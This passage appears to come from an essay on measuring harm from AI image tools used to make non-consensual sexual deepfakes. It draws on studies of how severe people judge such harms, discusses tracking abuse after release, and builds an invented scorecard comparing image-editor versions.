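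People may use a tool because it is easy to use, even if its pictures are poor. DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users, and Ding and colleagues say that the less realistic images of that period were still extremely harmful. They base this on accounts by researchers, journalists and activists, not on a comparison with more realistic fakes. Still, measuring how much effort DeepNude took to use would have given a reason to worry about it, regardless of image quality.

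To measure reach, a tester can count the steps between making a picture and showing it to an audience, and note whether the audience is likely to know the target. Platforms can also count views and shares. The developer of a downloadable model can't count either, because users run the model on their own computers and post the results elsewhere. A test of the model alone covers only a small part of the system that supports this abuse. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology in that system, including search engines, app stores and payment processors.

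Who sees a picture can matter more than how many people see it. A woman may mind a picture more if it reaches her mother and her manager than if a thousand strangers see it.

### How severe people consider the harm

Severity ratings can give some kinds of picture more weight than others. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, asked 52 people to sort 20 kinds of harmful content from most to least severe and explain their choices. The participants read descriptions because some of the material is illegal to possess and looking at examples could be traumatic.

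From the explanations, the researchers identified four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. They also identified eight things that affect severity:

- **Perspective:** whether someone causes the harm, sees it or is its target.
- **Intent:** whether it seems deliberate.
- **Agency:** whether the person harmed had a choice.
- **Experience:** whether the person judging has been through something similar.
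- **Scale:** how many people take part or suffer.
- **Urgency:** how quickly someone needs to act.
- **Vulnerability:** how exposed the target is to harm.
- **Sphere:** whether it happens in public or in private.

Realism isn't on the list, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the descriptions didn't involve comparing genuine images with fakes. Participants also disagreed about whether public or private harm is worse, so an evaluator can't assume that a public picture always deserves more weight.

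These judgments come from 40 experts, most of whom worked on content moderation or policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Some participants had suffered online or offline abuse, but Scheuerman and colleagues didn't recruit them for that reason. One participant ranked non-consensual sexual images as less severe because people choose to share private pictures. That reasoning blames the victim, and it makes no sense for a fake made from a school photograph.

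Scales written by outsiders can understate the harm of sexual fakes in other ways. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), labellers rated harmful videos as low, medium or high in severity, and the low group typically included humorous or satirical treatments of sensitive subjects. *BingoGuard* (2025), a tool for moderating AI-written text, has a privacy scale on which the impact is individual at the third level and collective at the fourth, the highest. Both choices may suit their original purposes, but an evaluator who applied them to a sexual fake of one pupil, made as a joke, would rate it as less severe both because it was meant to be funny and because it targeted only one person.

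Other researchers have started with people who say they were harmed. Revealing Reality's *How people are harmed online testing a model from a user perspective* (2022) did this in the UK, and accepted that participants might define harm differently from the law. For *Beyond Harassment* (2026), disabled people rated harms they had experienced in social virtual reality, where users meet as avatars. The most common harms weren't the ones they rated worst. On average, they rated having to conceal a disability worst, and they generally gave higher ratings to harms that affected their offline lives and lower ratings to harms that passed quickly. Evaluators could ask people depicted in sexual fakes similar questions, such as how long the effects lasted and what they stopped doing as a result.

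Severity ratings also vary between countries. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content. People in Egypt ranked non-consensual intimate images of adults as more severe than the other groups of countries did, and people in Brazil and the United States ranked them as less severe. A single set of weights would therefore represent some countries poorly, although these are ordinary users' opinions and don't show that Egyptian victims suffer more. An evaluator could publish results under several sets of weights and say whether the ranking of models changes.

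The choice of scale also affects how severe a harm appears. Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate how upsetting each kind of content was on a five-point scale. They also asked how large a fine the person who posted it should pay, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it, with no upper limit. Americans rated child exploitation imagery only 1.9 times as severe as clickbait on the five-point scale, compared with about 15 times on the unlimited scale. An evaluator who added up five-point scores would conclude that two clickbait posts are worse than one image of child exploitation.

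### Abuse after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can count confirmed cases of abuse, reports from the people depicted and repeat offenders. Outsiders can usually count only public pictures, as Fontana and colleagues did with Grok, and that count doesn't show how many people were hurt. Nobody can count pictures made on a private computer and shared in a closed group.

Even incomplete incident counts can show that evaluators are testing for the wrong thing. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that research on detecting deepfakes still follows the fears of 2017 to 2019, when people mainly expected convincing fakes of public figures. In the incidents recorded between 2022 and 2026, the main harms were intimate images made by victims' peers, scam calls with cloned voices, and fraud that played on people's emotions. This is a reason to choose tests based on what people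 actually do with these tools. Some of those tests would still measure realism, because cloned voices need to sound real.

Counts of abuse after release come too late to protect the first victims. A developer can reduce this problem by using figures from an earlier version or a similar product, releasing a new feature to a small group first, and deciding in advance how much abuse would make it withdraw the feature. Some people will still get hurt during the trial, so the developer should use these counts to check earlier tests, not replace them.

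### A scorecard for an image editor

A scorecard could combine these measures. Suppose a developer has an image editor that too often complies with requests to sexualise people in photographs. The developer tries one version that draws nude bodies badly and another that refuses most degrading requests. Testers send each version the same 1,000 degrading requests and 1,000 harmless ones, using photographs of invented adults. They choose the mix of degrading requests to reflect how severe people depicted in such pictures consider each kind to be. The numbers below are invented.

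| Measure | Original | Draws bodies badly | Refuses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading requests fulfilled | 400 | 400 | 40 |
| Fulfilled, and viewers recognise the person | 360 | 360 | 36 |
| Fulfilled, recognisable and passes as real | 288 | 36 | 29 |
| Typical time for a novice to get one picture | 1 minute | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Steps needed to post it publicly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 | 10 | 60 |

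If the testers looked only at pictures that pass as real, the two fixes would seem almost equally good, with 36 and 29 pictures. But the version that draws badly still produces ten times as many recognisable pictures. Using *s* for the harm of a crude fake relative to a convincing one, the totals are:

draws bodies badly: 36 + 324*s*

refuses more: 29 + 7*s*

If a crude fake does a tenth as much harm as a convincing one, the first total is about 68 and the second about 30. If it does just as much harm, drawing bodies badly achieves nothing because the total is 360 before and after the fix. The version that refuses more does better at every value of *s*, but it also refuses six times as many harmless requests as the original.

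The developer could set a separate limit for each row instead of adding the rows together, so poor picture quality couldn't offset a high rate of compliance. After release, it would add rows for confirmed abuse and reports from victims.

Those reports could also show whether the scorecard works. Researchers would score a range of editors before release. Then, for each editor, they would divide the number of people who reported that someone had used it to make a degrading picture of them by the number of edits. If the scorecard is valid, the editors that scored worst should have the highest rates. With only eleven editors, the rank correlation would have to be above about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

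The researchers should then test how well realism alone predicts the reports. If it predicts them as well as the full scorecard does, the extra testing isn't worth doing. If it adds nothing to the other measures, evaluators can stop scoring realism for sexual images, though they would still need it for fraud.

Reports are an imperfect measure of harm, because people can report only what they know about. An image editor that posts its pictures publicly will attract more reports partly because more victims see the pictures. Victims may also not know which tool someone used, although the marks that the EU now requires generators to add to their output could help.

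A survey of the general public would reach people who never reported anything, but it would have to be very large. The survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries by Umbach and colleagues found only about 367 people who said they had been depicted in deepfake pornography. If these cases were split equally among eleven editors, each editor would account for only about 33 people. Still, a survey that also included questions about each picture and its audience could provide the first direct estimate of *s*.

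The scorecard could also look wrong if a developer saw a bad score and fixed the editor before release. Few people would then report abuse, and the original score would seem like a false alarm even though it had prompted the fix. To avoid this, researchers would need to score the version that the public received.
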